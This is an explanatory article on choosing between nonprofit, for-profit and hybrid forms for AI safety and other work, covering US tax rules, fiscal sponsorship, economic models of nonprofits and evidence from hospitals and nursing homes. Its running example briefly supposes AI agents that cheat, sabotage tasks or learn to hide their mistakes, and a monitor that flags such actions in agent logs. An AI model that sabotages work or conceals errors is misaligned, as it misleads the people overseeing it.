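# Nonprofit or for-profit: choosing an organisational form for work on AI safety and other problems

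## What nonprofits, for-profits and hybrids are

An organisation's legal form determines who controls it, who may take money out of it and who gets its property if it closes. A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but it has no owners and may not pay the surplus out. A for-profit company has owners, who are entitled to its profits and can sell their shares. A hybrid combines investors' money with a mission that has some legal force. Founders who want to solve public problems, including those working on AI safety, use all of these forms.

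AI safety work includes research, testing and policy work meant to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers never intended. It produces both findings that anyone can read for free and tools that customers might buy.

In an invented example, four engineers have a method for detecting misbehaviour in AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision. The method scans the log of an agent's actions and flags any that look like cheating or sabotage. The team has a prototype but no money. Two companies would pay to use the prototype, and a foundation might give the team a grant.

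As a charity, the team could accept the grant and bill the two companies, but it could not sell shares to investors. The charity would own the method, and its board could dismiss the founders. As an ordinary company, the team could sell a fifth of its shares to a venture capital firm and pay its engineers partly in shares. It could later sell the whole business to an AI developer, which might improve the method or shelve it. A public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose charter names a public benefit, could do the same, but its directors would have to balance that benefit against shareholders' interests. If an existing charity agreed to house the project, the team could take the grant before setting up its own organisation.

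Charitably minded people tend to pick the nonprofit by default, according to *Don't default to nonprofit*, Manifund's guide for people starting AI safety projects. Manifund, which runs a funding platform, thinks this is a mistake because people can also do good through a company. Whether a company is the better choice for a given project depends more on money and incentives than on law, but the law determines what each form can do.

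### The rule against paying out profits

A nonprofit is an organisation that may not pay its surplus to the people who control it, a rule economists call the nondistribution constraint. In the United States, this rule comes first from state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains that nonprofits generally cannot distribute assets to those in control and must use them for the organisation's purpose.

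A nonprofit can charge customers and end the year with money left over, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose the four engineers run a nonprofit that earns $1.2 million in fees and spends $900,000. It can put the remaining $300,000 into a reserve or spend it on a fifth engineer or more computing power, but it can't pay the money to the founders or the board as a dividend. Manifund, a nonprofit, pays for most of its operations with a 5% fee on donations that pass through its platform.

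A nonprofit can pay salaries without breaking the rule, because they are payment for work. It can also borrow money and pay interest on the loan. It can't sell equity, because a share is a claim on future profits and on whatever remains when the organisation closes, and a nonprofit can't honour either claim. If the detection project were a nonprofit, an investor could lend it $2 million and be repaid, or donate the money, but could not buy a 20% stake.

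The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721, the “Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026”* (2026), written by Congress's tax staff, explains that under present rules a charity may carry on some trade unrelated to its purpose without endangering its status, but may not operate primarily to do so. Income from unrelated business can be taxable. If the team sold agent monitoring that advanced its research mission, it would have a case for calling the business related. If it also designed websites to pay the rent, it would have to keep that work small and probably pay tax on the income.

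### Charity status in the United States

Nonprofit status and tax-exempt status are different. States create nonprofits, and the IRS, the federal tax authority, recognises some of them as exempt from income tax. Most founders of public-interest projects want status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers organisations with religious, charitable, scientific, educational and a few other purposes. Its main attraction is that donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

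One of those other purposes is "testing for public safety", which could describe a group that tests AI agents. According to the IRS's *Exemption requirements 501(c)(3) organizations*, organisations with this purpose pay no income tax but, unlike other 501(c)(3) bodies, cannot receive tax-deductible gifts. A team that publishes research on how agents misbehave therefore has reason to check whether a scientific or educational purpose fits its work instead.

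To get 501(c)(3) status, founders usually incorporate under state law and then apply to the IRS. If the IRS hasn't acted within 270 days, the founders can ask a federal court to declare the organisation's status. The IRS presumes that every 501(c)(3) organisation is a private foundation unless it shows that it qualifies as a public charity, generally through broad public support. This is a hurdle for a project with a single big funder. Private foundations owe tax on any lobbying and face stricter rules on dealings with insiders.

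#### Private benefit and pay

*The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) distinguishes two prohibitions on private gain from charities. "Private inurement", which is banned absolutely, means that insiders, people with control or influence over the organisation, get its earnings or assets for themselves. "Private benefit" covers gains to anybody, insider or not, and the IRS tolerates an amount that is incidental to the public good achieved. If one of the engineers' customers fixes a dangerous agent and makes more money as a result, that gain looks incidental. The gain would be much harder to defend if the charity gave one AI company exclusive use of the method for a token price.

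A charity may still pay people well. The IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* defines reasonable compensation as what a similar enterprise would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances, counting bonuses, severance and benefits as well as salary. Under the IRS's *Rebuttable presumption* rules, pay is presumed reasonable if board members without a conflict of interest approved it beforehand, relied on data about comparable pay, and recorded their reasons at the time. The IRS can then overturn that presumption only by showing that the pay was unreasonable.

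The penalties for breaking this rule fall mainly on individuals. If a public charity pays its chief executive $500,000 for work worth $300,000, the executive owes a tax of 25% of the $200,000 excess, or $50,000. The executive owes a further 200%, or $400,000, if the excess isn't corrected in time. Board members who knowingly approved the deal owe 10%, or $20,000, which is also the maximum for this tax on one transaction. The IRS can impose these taxes instead of revoking the charity's tax-exempt status, or in addition to revoking it.

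Very high pay is subject to a separate tax even when it is reasonable. A tax-exempt employer owes 21% of whatever it pays a covered employee above $1 million in a year, so a $1.5 million package would cost a further $105,000. The rule once had little relevance to research nonprofits, but it matters more for a charity that tries to hire people away from AI companies. *IRS Intends to Issue Proposed Regulations for Executive Compensation at Tax-Exempt Groups* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the IRS plan new rules on this tax, so the details may change.

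#### Politics

A 501(c)(3) organisation may not support or oppose candidates for public office. It may lobby for or against legislation, but only as an insubstantial part of its activities. The statute sets no numerical threshold, but the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of an organisation's spending. Most charities other than churches and private foundations can choose to be held to a numerical limit instead.

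So the four engineers could publish a report on how often agents sabotage tasks, hold a public forum on it and spend some of their time arguing for a bill. If passing the bill became their main activity, they would need a different status, usually that of a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4). These organisations can lobby without limit to further their purpose, but donors generally can't deduct their gifts. Groups that want both unlimited lobbying and deductible gifts often set up one organisation of each kind and keep their finances separate.

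#### Who enforces the rules

The IRS can revoke a charity's status. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and can investigate a charity and go to court to stop it from diverting its assets. This is why critics who wanted to block OpenAI's restructuring wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in April 2025. The legal scholar Weiss recounts the episode in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*.

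Almost nobody else has comparable power. A donor or rival who thinks a charity has abused its exemption can send the IRS a complaint form, but confidentiality rules stop the IRS from revealing whether it followed up. Federal courts very rarely hear an outsider's suit over an organisation's exemption. A charity must, however, let anyone inspect its application for exemption and its last three annual returns.

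Under the IRS's *Organizational test*, a charity must also dedicate its assets permanently to an exempt purpose, so if it closes, they go to such a purpose or to a government for public use. An organisation whose articles would give the assets to members or shareholders fails the test. For the detection project, this is the hardest part to undo, because founders who put the method into a charity and later regret it can't simply take it back.

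### Working inside an existing charity

The engineers could postpone most of this through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity, the fiscal sponsor, houses a project and receives tax-deductible gifts for it. The House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lists as advantages that the project need not incorporate, apply for its own tax exemption or file its own annual return.

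Practitioners use several versions of sponsorship. In one, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which employs the engineers, signs their contracts and normally owns the detection method. In another, the team forms a separate organisation and the sponsor passes donated money to it as grants. The sponsor usually keeps an agreed share of the money as a fee.

Either way, the sponsor has to keep final control over how the money is spent. If it just forwards gifts to someone who isn't tax-exempt, the law treats them as gifts to that person, and the donor can lose the deduction. The Joint Committee on Taxation cites a 1943 case in which a donor could not deduct payments made to a charity but earmarked for one particular child. So a founder who describes a sponsor as "just a bank account" either has misunderstood the arrangement or has a sponsor that is taking a risk.

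The law on fiscal sponsorship is unsettled, and the tax code doesn't define the term. A Treasury lawyer told a conference in May that the IRS would define it for the first time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy*. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9721, would require sponsors to report the parties, money, activities and dates of each arrangement. A sponsor that acted as an improper conduit would owe a tax of 20% of the sum it passed on, and a further 100% if it failed to correct the transfer. The House Ways and Means Committee voted 23 to 15 on July 22, 2026 to send the bill to the full House, according to its *Votes of the Committee* (2026). *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026), from Adler & Colvin, a law firm that advises nonprofits, reports that leaders of the nonprofit sector have asked legislators to withdraw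 and clarify the bill. The proposed taxes alone give sponsors a reason to supervise their projects more closely.

### Companies, and nonprofits that own them

American startups typically organise as Delaware corporations, which Weiss attributes to tax, investors' expectations and lower transaction costs. Shareholders elect the directors, and in practice the founders, the investors or both control the company. The company can raise money by selling shares, and if it closes, the shareholders get whatever is left after its creditors are paid.

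An ordinary company doesn't have to maximise profit at the expense of safety. Weiss argues that directors have wide discretion to spend on safety and ethics, so long as they can plausibly connect the spending to the company's long-run value, and that courts rarely second-guess them. The engineers could give their method away to academics on those grounds. But the law only permits this and doesn't require it, so the giveaway would last only as long as the people in control wanted it to. If new owners stopped it, no attorney general would step in to defend the original mission.

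The PBC adds a duty to balance that mission against shareholders' interests, though the means of enforcing the duty are weak. It is still a for-profit company, so it issues shares, can pay dividends, and gets no charity status.

A nonprofit can also own all or part of a company, as OpenAI's nonprofit parent has done. The four engineers' charity might publish research while its company sold monitoring to businesses. The company could sell some of its shares to investors, and the dividends it paid the charity would fund more research. The ban on private benefit would still apply to dealings between the charity and the company. If the charity licensed its method to the company for far less than it was worth, the outside investors would gain part of the difference.

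The nearest British forms are the charity and the community interest company. A charity must have only charitable purposes and serve the public benefit. A community interest company can issue shares and pay limited dividends, but an "asset lock" reserves its property for the community.

The table compares the American forms by their formal rights. Weiss warns that control can also be informal, because whoever supplies the money or computing power that an AI startup needs can sway its decisions without a board seat.

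| Form | Who controls it | Who may receive profits | Main sources of money | Who can enforce the purpose | What happens to assets on closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit with 501(c)(3) status | Its board; there are no owners | Nobody | Gifts, grants, fees, loans | The IRS and state attorneys general | They go to another exempt purpose or to a government for public use |
| Fiscally sponsored project (housed inside the sponsor) | The sponsor's board; project leaders run daily work | Nobody | Gifts and grants through the sponsor, sometimes fees | The sponsor; the IRS and attorneys general oversee the sponsor | They stay with the sponsor or pass to another charity |
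| Ordinary corporation | Directors whom the shareholders elect | Shareholders | Equity, sales, loans | Usually nobody outside the company | Creditors first, then shareholders |
| PBC | Directors whom the shareholders elect | Shareholders | Equity, sales, loans | Shareholders, within limits | Creditors first, then shareholders |
| Nonprofit that owns a company | The nonprofit's board, through its voting rights in the company | The nonprofit and any other shareholders of the company | Gifts to the nonprofit; equity and sales at the company | The IRS and attorneys general, through the nonprofit | The company's remainder goes to its shareholders; the nonprofit's share stays with an exempt purpose |

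## Why economists think nonprofits exist

People who found a nonprofit give up the right to sell shares in it and to keep its profits. Economists have long asked why anyone would do this, and why donors and customers would prefer such an organisation. Tax breaks are part of the reason, but probably not the main part. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, note that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, began long before the United States introduced its income tax, and that volunteers, who get no tax deduction for their time, supply nearly 40% of nonprofits' labour. The other explanations depend on what an organisation produces and whether the people paying for it can check what they got.

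### Goods that people can use without paying

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that a supplier can't easily withhold from people who haven't paid. The standard example is a lighthouse, but published research findings are public goods too.

Suppose the four engineers from the earlier example could establish, for $20 million, that a common way of training AI agents teaches them to hide their mistakes. Ten companies that run agents would each save $10 million by switching to another training method. The finding would therefore be worth $100 million to society, or $80 million more than it costs. But the finding fits in one sentence, and anybody could act on it once it was public. The engineers could charge only $5 million in total, for helping companies switch. As a business they would lose $15 million, so no investor looking for a return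 would back them.

The ten companies could split the cost, each paying $2 million and coming out $8 million ahead. But a company that refused to pay while the others went ahead would gain the full $10 million, so each has a reason to refuse, and none would pay $20 million alone for a $10 million benefit. This is the free-rider problem. A donor who cares about the total benefit, not just one company's share, could solve it with a gift of $15 million.

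Governments exist partly to solve this problem, since they can tax everybody who benefits. In *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy*, the economist Weisbrod (1972) explained why they leave some of it unsolved. His diagram has seven voters who share the cost of a public good equally but want different amounts of it. To add numbers to the diagram, suppose each unit costs $700, or $100 per voter, and at this price the first voter wants one unit, the second wants two, and so on up to seven. Four of the seven will vote for a fourth unit, but only three will vote for a fifth. Under majority rule the government supplies four, the amount the middle voter wants, and voters five, six and seven go without additional units they would have paid their share of.

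Weisbrod says these frustrated voters can move elsewhere or form a smaller unit of government. They can also buy a private substitute, such as ship's radar instead of a lighthouse, sprinklers instead of a fire brigade, or locks and dogs instead of police. Buyers have more control over a private substitute, but they tend to choose the version that protects themselves and ignore any benefit to their neighbours. Finally, the voters can pay a voluntary organisation to supply more of the public good, and Weisbrod thinks many nonprofits arise this way.

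The nonprofit also has a free-rider problem. If voters five, six and seven fund a fifth unit themselves, each pays $233 instead of $100, because the other four enjoy it without contributing. Weisbrod therefore calls voluntary provision a "second best". He thinks some people give anyway because of social pressure, gratitude or the chance to have their name on a hospital wing. He also uses the model to explain tax deductions for gifts. The fourth voter won't pay a full share of a fifth unit but would benefit from it somewhat, so a majority might well vote to subsidise other people's donations.

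His theory also predicts that nonprofits will provide a new public good before government does. People don't all start wanting the good at once, so at first the majority votes for none of it and the minority turns to nonprofits. In 16th-century England, where government provided few civilian services, private philanthropy paid for schools, hospitals, toll-free roads, fire-fighting equipment and harbour cleaning. If this is right, we should expect philanthropists to fund AI safety research before governments do. We should also expect companies to sell private substitutes for published findings about how agents misbehave, such as licensed monitoring software, just as they sell radar as a substitute for lighthouses.

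### Buyers and donors who can't check

Weisbrod's argument explains why somebody other than a customer or a taxpayer might have to pay, but not why that person should pay a nonprofit. A donor with $15 million could hire a company to do the research.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known answer in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Sometimes the people paying for a service can't judge what they received, so they can't hold the seller to the bargain, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. Suppose a donor pays $1 million for 1,000 experiments on AI agents and sees only a summary of the results. A company could run 600 experiments and give the $400,000 it saved to its owners. A nonprofit could also run only 600, but it wouldn't be allowed to pay out the savings as profit. Since the people running the nonprofit gain less by cheating, the donor has some reason to trust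 them more.

Hansmann applied the argument to customers as well as donors. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) gives two of the standard examples. A patient who needs a hospital in an emergency can't shop around, and parents may struggle to judge the "complex and subtle service" that a college provides.

Scholars disagree about how far the argument applies beyond donors. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, thinks it works only for donors, and that nonprofits built around customers' needs solve a different problem. Donors certainly find it harder to judge what they pay for, because someone else receives it, whereas a parent paying for college at least hears from the student. Hwang and Lund object that parents can now learn a good deal from college rankings, and that nonprofits control successful businesses whose customers need no help judging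 the product, such as Carlsberg's beer, Hershey's chocolate and IKEA's furniture. But those are mostly companies with a foundation or trust above them, and few people buying a beer know who owns the brewery. The examples show that a business can prosper without ordinary shareholders in control, but they are limited evidence about whether a donor should trust a nonprofit.

Much AI safety research fits Hansmann's account. A funder who reads a paper on deceptive agents may not be able to tell whether the researchers left out runs with unfavourable results.

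### The Glaeser–Shleifer model

Hansmann's argument is about whom buyers and donors trust. The Harvard economists Glaeser and Shleifer turned it into a model of what a founder would choose, and showed that even a completely selfish founder may want to give up the profits.

In the model, the founder first picks a legal form, then sells one unit of a product at a price P, and then decides how good to make it. A court can't verify the quality, written q, so the buyer can't sue if it is poor. Glaeser and Shleifer think this assumption fits many cases better than the assumption that buyers don't know the quality. For example, a parent may know that a school has hired worse teachers but be unable to prove a breach of contract.

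Quality q costs c(q) in cash, and each further improvement costs more than the one before. Economists write the cost of a small further improvement as c'(q). The founder also suffers a non-monetary loss of b for every unit of missing quality. This loss could be a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

Consider a for-profit founder who has already been paid. P is fixed, so cutting quality slightly saves c'(q) and costs b in shame. The founder keeps cutting as long as the saving is larger, and stops where

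c'(q) = b.

Suppose c(q) = q²/2, so c'(q) = q, and suppose b = 1. At a quality of 3, a small cut saves money at a rate of 3 and causes shame at a rate of 1, so the founder cuts. The founder stops cutting at a quality of 1, where the two rates are equal.

A nonprofit founder can't take the savings home. The money has to go on what the paper calls perquisites, such as nicer offices, longer holidays or an easier working day. The founder values a dollar of perks at only d dollars, where d is less than 1. The same cut in quality is now worth only d × c'(q), while the shame is still b, so this founder stops where d × c'(q) = b, or

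c'(q) = b/d.

With d = 0.5, quality is 2, twice the level the for-profit founder chooses. The two founders have the same costs and the same conscience, but the nonprofit founder chooses higher quality because she gains only half as much from cutting it.

#### When the founder still prefers a company

Buyers in the model know which form the founder chose, work out what quality to expect and pay accordingly, so a nonprofit can charge more. The founder has to decide whether the higher price makes up for having to take the surplus as perks.

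Glaeser and Shleifer write the price as P = z − m(q* − q), where z is what buyers would pay for a product of benchmark quality q*, and m is how much less they would pay for each unit that the actual quality, q, falls below q*. With z = 10, q* = 3 and the other numbers as before, the table compares buyers who care moderately about quality (m = 2) with buyers who care a lot (m = 4).

| | Company, m = 2 | Nonprofit, m = 2 | Company, m = 4 | Nonprofit, m = 4 |
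|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Price | 6 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost of that quality | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Surplus | 5.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 5.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Shame at falling short of 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Founder's payoff | 3.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |

When m is 2 the founder does better with a company, even though the nonprofit would have a slightly larger surplus. When m is 4 the nonprofit wins, and the for-profit founder would rather not have started. The two forms break even at m = 3. (The paper's main text prints this condition backwards, with nonprofits below the threshold, and calls the cost function concave when it should be convex. The proof and the discussion have both right.)

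A founder with a very profitable product also does better by choosing a company. If z were 20 instead of 10, with m still at 4, the founder would get 9.5 from a company and 6 from a nonprofit, because turning a big surplus into perks wastes so much of it. A company is also the better choice when d is very low, because the founder would get almost nothing out of a nonprofit's perks.

Founders who care more about quality usually lean towards the nonprofit form. People already famous for their commitment are an exception. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have reassured everybody while running a for-profit. Unknown founders have more use for nonprofit status as evidence of good intentions. It is good evidence only if they can't take the money and then convert to a company, which Glaeser and Shleifer think the law limits fairly well.

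Customers who can't easily judge quality can also be protected in other ways. Hospitals are often nonprofit and doctors' practices usually are not. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest this is because patients can more easily switch doctors or get a second opinion. Diamond sellers don't need to be nonprofits because an independent institute can certify the stones. The institute is a nonprofit, presumably to make it harder for sellers to corrupt. Organisations that test AI models face a similar risk of corruption.

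The best form for the engineers' monitoring software depends largely on whether customers can test it. If a customer can plant fake sabotage in an agent's log and see whether the software finds it, the contract can specify a detection rate, and a for-profit company is adequate. If nobody knows how to imitate the failures that matter, the founders have more to gain by forming a nonprofit and giving up the right to take its profits.

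#### What a gift does

In the model, donors also have a reason to prefer nonprofits even without a tax deduction. A gift to a for-profit founder doesn't change the condition c'(q) = b, so the founder keeps the money and makes the same product.

Glaeser and Shleifer assume that a nonprofit's founder values each extra dollar of perks, such as office renovations, less than the last. Suppose a gift lowers the value of one more dollar of perks from 50 cents to 40. The founder now stops cutting quality where c'(q) = 1/0.4, and quality rises from 2 to 2.5 without the donor having to specify it in a contract.

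By the same logic, gifts to an organisation that already has plenty of money achieve less. Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why state universities have raised less from donors than private ones, and why some well-endowed institutions take care to stay short of cash. An AI safety nonprofit that wins a large government contract might lose donors for the same reason.

### If good work is tiring

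All of this assumes that cutting quality saves only money. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, objects that it also saves effort, which nonprofit managers value as much as anyone else. According to the article, managers of both nonprofits and for-profits will therefore cheat on quality. Buyers who can't tell good work from bad then refuse to pay for good work, and the price falls until everyone sells the worst version. The article adds that the nonprofit form isn't a reliable signal of quality, because inefficient providers give up even less than efficient ones by adopting it.

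We can add this objection to the model by assuming that each unit of quality requires e of personal effort from the founder, as well as cash. The for-profit founder now stops raising quality where c'(q) = b − e, and the nonprofit founder where c'(q) = (b − e)/d. If e is 0.5, quality falls from 1 to 0.5 in the for-profit and from 2 to 1 in the nonprofit. If e is 1, the effort cancels out the shame and quality is zero in both.

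So the article's bleak conclusion holds when effort outweighs conscience and reputation. Otherwise, the nonprofit keeps an advantage, though a smaller one. The form therefore protects against some kinds of cheating better than others. It weakens the temptation to save money by buying less computing power for an experiment, but does very little to make a tired researcher check the data a second time. Studies of hospitals and nursing homes give some idea of how much this matters in practice.

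### Waste, capture and slow growth

The general case against nonprofits is that nobody owns them, so nobody loses money personally when management wastes it. When a company overpays an executive, its shareholders stand to receive a smaller dividend, and they can vote against the directors or sell their shares. Hwang and Lund note that state attorneys general generally lack the resources and incentives to supervise nonprofits carefully, and that donors may not watch them closely enough.

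In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (2002), which he wrote alone a year after the joint paper, Glaeser was much less comfortable with soft incentives. He observes that nonprofit boards usually choose their own successors, face no takeovers and can't sell their control to anybody who would use it better. He thinks this leaves managers with autonomy "almost unparalleled in the economy".

He expects senior staff to benefit most. In his model an organisation chooses one feature of what it makes, such as how far a university favours research over teaching. Customers pay less the further that feature moves from what they want. Staff want to move it away from what customers want, and they can make life unpleasant for a manager who resists. When money is short the manager has to please customers and donors. As the organisation gets richer it needs them less, and the staff increasingly get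 their way.

American universities are one of Glaeser's cases. In 1890 donors and trustees ran them and dismissed professors for religious views unrelated to their teaching. A century later academics had far more power, and universities had turned towards research. Hospitals began as donors' charities for the poor, and many of the richer ones became research institutions organised around their leading doctors. Art museums changed less, and Glaeser suggests this is because their wealth is in the art they own and they still need donors to buy more.

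Capture of this kind rarely shows up in the accounts. Boards can see salaries, so staff push for things that are harder to measure, including the freedom to choose their own work. A rich AI safety institute might come to study the problems its senior researchers find most interesting, and the researchers might sincerely believe those were the most important. In young and poor organisations, the risk is instead capture by donors. Glaeser expects donors who want influence to seek out small nonprofits they can control, which is fine if the donor has good judgement.

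Nonprofits can also be slow to change size. When demand for their work rises sharply, they have to wait for gifts, loans or their own surpluses to pay for expansion. When demand falls, they have no owners who lose money and so press them to shrink. Glaeser cites research showing that nonprofit hospitals respond to falling demand more slowly than for-profit ones.

Even so, Glaeser thinks most nonprofits do their jobs reasonably well, mainly because they compete for customers and donors. He calls the looting of endowments "almost unheard of". Hwang and Lund credit purpose. They argue that a mission staff believe in gives managers direction, makes people work harder, and gives outsiders a standard to hold the organisation to. They think nonprofits have an advantage here, because giving up profits makes the mission more believable. Their evidence relies heavily on organisations that have thrived,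 and they acknowledge that this kind of success is difficult to quantify, so it's hard to know how often a mission fails to discipline anyone.

How much either reassurance is worth to a donor depends on what the organisation sells. A university that neglects its students will eventually lose some of them, but a nonprofit that publishes its research for free has no customers to lose, and only its donors can punish it if it becomes complacent. Yet according to Weisbrod's argument, nonprofits should produce free research, and donors who fund it have to do the checking that customers would otherwise do.

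### Harm to people outside the deal

In economics, a negative externality is a harm that falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Pollution is the usual example. If an AI company sells a model that criminals use to attack a hospital, the company has harmed patients who never dealt with it.

Glaeser and Shleifer's argument depends on the victim of bad quality being a buyer, an employee or a donor, who can see the nonprofit form, feel safer and offer better terms. The hospital's patients are none of these, so they can't offer better terms. If customers don't care about a safety feature that protects only strangers, m is zero for that feature. In the earlier example, with z = 10, the founder would get 7.5 from a company and 3 from a nonprofit, so a self-interested founder would choose the company. The model therefore predicts for-profits in the markets where strangers bear the harm.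 Competition won't correct this, because it pushes sellers towards what customers want.

The legal form still has some effect through the founder's conscience. Suppose concern for strangers raises b from 1 to 1.5. Quality then rises from 1 to 1.5 in a company, and from 2 to 3 in a nonprofit. The nonprofit form doubles the quality that a given level of concern produces, so it makes no difference if b is zero.

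It also stops working if the people in charge want something that the surplus can buy. Nonprofit managers may not care about nicer offices, but they may care a lot about being the first to build a powerful system. If they value a dollar spent on that goal at 90 cents, d is 0.9 and quality is 1.1, barely better than the company's. A nonprofit AI developer in a race could cut its safety testing for much the same reasons as a for-profit rival. For either of them to take harm to strangers into account, someone has to make that harm costly to the developer, for instance through legal liability, a tax or regulation, or else pay for the missing safety work directly.

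## What studies of hospitals, nursing homes and microfinance found

Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts that nonprofits will cut quality less than companies do when buyers can't enforce it. Researchers can test this in hospitals, nursing homes and microfinance, where nonprofits and companies do roughly the same job and some of the results can be counted. The average differences in quality are mostly small, and some vanish in better-designed studies. Nonprofit and for-profit microfinance lenders differ more in which customers they serve.

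### Hospitals and dialysis centres

The best-known evidence on hospitals is a 2002 meta-analysis by Devereaux and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies. *Does Ownership Matter?*, an overview of reviews comparing healthcare providers, reports its main finding that adults treated at for-profit hospitals in the United States were 2% more likely to die than those treated at nonprofits (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). If 50 of every 1,000 patients die at a nonprofit hospital, a 2% relative increase means that 51 die at a for-profit one.

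The pooled studies covered about 36 million patients between 1982 and 1995, most of them on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Their main weakness is that nobody assigned patients to hospitals at random, so one kind of hospital may have treated sicker people. The researchers adjusted for this with administrative records, which describe illness only crudely. Where studies gave results before and after the adjustment, nonprofits compared better with for-profits after it. This suggests that nonprofits had sicker patients, and that a cruder adjustment would understate their advantage.

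The studies also disagreed more than chance would explain. Of the 14 results for adults, six significantly favoured nonprofits, one significantly favoured for-profits and seven showed no clear difference. Ferguson (2002), in *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality*, counts only 12 studies behind the 14 results, so the results are less independent than those of 14 separate studies would be.

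Two of the studies suggest that staffing may be part of the cause. For-profit hospitals employed fewer highly skilled staff per bed, and when the researchers compared hospitals with similar staffing, the excess deaths at for-profits fell from 6% to 4% in one study and from 3% to 1% in the other. Patients can't easily judge how many pharmacists or specialists a hospital employs, so the model would lead us to expect cuts there. Despite having fewer highly skilled staff, for-profit hospitals received 19% higher payments for care in a later meta-analysis by Devereaux and colleagues, also covered in the overview, though the studies it combined disagreed even more widely.

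Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, looks like an even better test because the treatment is much the same everywhere. Devereaux and colleagues pooled eight studies and found a 9% higher risk of death at for-profit centres. But *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities*, a study of Americans who began treatment between 1998 and 2003, found similar death rates at for-profit and nonprofit centres. The for-profit centres did better on some standard laboratory measures, such as how much waste each session removed from the blood, but a smaller share of their patients were on the transplant waiting list. Centres lose revenue when a patient gets a new kidney, which gives them a financial reason to be slow about referrals, although the study doesn't establish that this caused the difference.

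*Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* shows that such comparisons can depend on which factors are adjusted for. In data on 400,040 dialysis patients, those at nonprofit centres had 4% fewer hospital admissions after adjustment for age, race, sex and time on dialysis. The gap shrank to 2% once the researchers also adjusted for region and how long the centre had been under the same ownership. It disappeared when they also adjusted for whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. This last step left out patients with missing records, so the comparison isn't perfectly like for like, but a centre can't be credited with care that patients received before they arrived.

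Newer hospital data are also mixed. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a study of American heart attack patients, found that 6.26% of those treated at for-profits and 6.53% of those treated at nonprofits died in hospital. For-profits spent about $4,300 less on the first stay, but more of their patients were readmitted within 30 days.

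### Hospitals that changed form

A nonprofit hospital and a for-profit one can differ in their neighbourhood, buildings, patients and history, and no researcher can adjust for all of these differences. When a hospital converts from nonprofit to for-profit, most of these factors stay the same for a while, so researchers can compare the hospital before and after the conversion.

Researchers also need to compare these hospitals with similar ones that didn't convert, because medicine changes over time. Suppose deaths at converting hospitals fall from 100 to 96 per 1,000 patients, and deaths at the others fall from 100 to 95. Deaths at the converting hospitals fell, but by one per 1,000 less than we would have expected without the conversion.

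A 2014 JAMA study by Joynt, Orav and Jha compared Medicare patients at 237 hospitals that became for-profit with those at 631 matched hospitals (HealthDay, *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins*, 2014). Conversion improved the hospitals' finances, but the researchers found no effect on death rates or on how often hospitals followed recommended treatment. The share of poor or minority patients did not fall either. Jha told the Harvard Gazette that focusing on legal status is "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care (*Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014).

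That goes a little too far. A 2% relative difference in deaths could easily go undetected in a sample of this size, so the study makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't contradict Devereaux. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* reports that most earlier data, from conversions in the 1990s, showed both higher margins and higher mortality.

Hospitals don't convert to for-profit status at random, so studies of conversions don't isolate the effect of legal form. Many hospitals that convert are short of money, and the buyer may bring new equipment and managers as well as a profit motive. The studies measure the combined effect of these changes, which may be more useful to a founder wondering whether to convert later than the effect of legal form alone.

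### Nursing homes

Nursing home residents are often too frail to complain or move out, so contract failure should be worse here than in hospitals. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reports the results of the largest review, by Comondore and colleagues, which covered 82 studies. Nonprofit homes did about 11% better on the number or qualifications of their staff, and their residents had about 9% fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when carers don't move a person often enough. Nonprofits also looked slightly better on the use of physical restraints and failures in government inspections, but those differences could have been due to chance.

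In 40 of the 82 studies, every statistically significant result favoured nonprofits, and in three, every one favoured for-profits. The other 39 were mixed or found nothing significant. Comondore and colleagues estimated that American residents would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran all nursing homes. This estimate assumes that ownership caused the difference, but the studies mostly compare different homes with different residents.

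*Where's the evidence?*, a review of the economics of residential care for older people, found six studies that compared for-profit homes' costs with those of other homes. The for-profit homes were the cheapest in all six. This complicates the comparison, because a cheaper home with fewer nurses may be skimping on care or may be offering what some families can afford.

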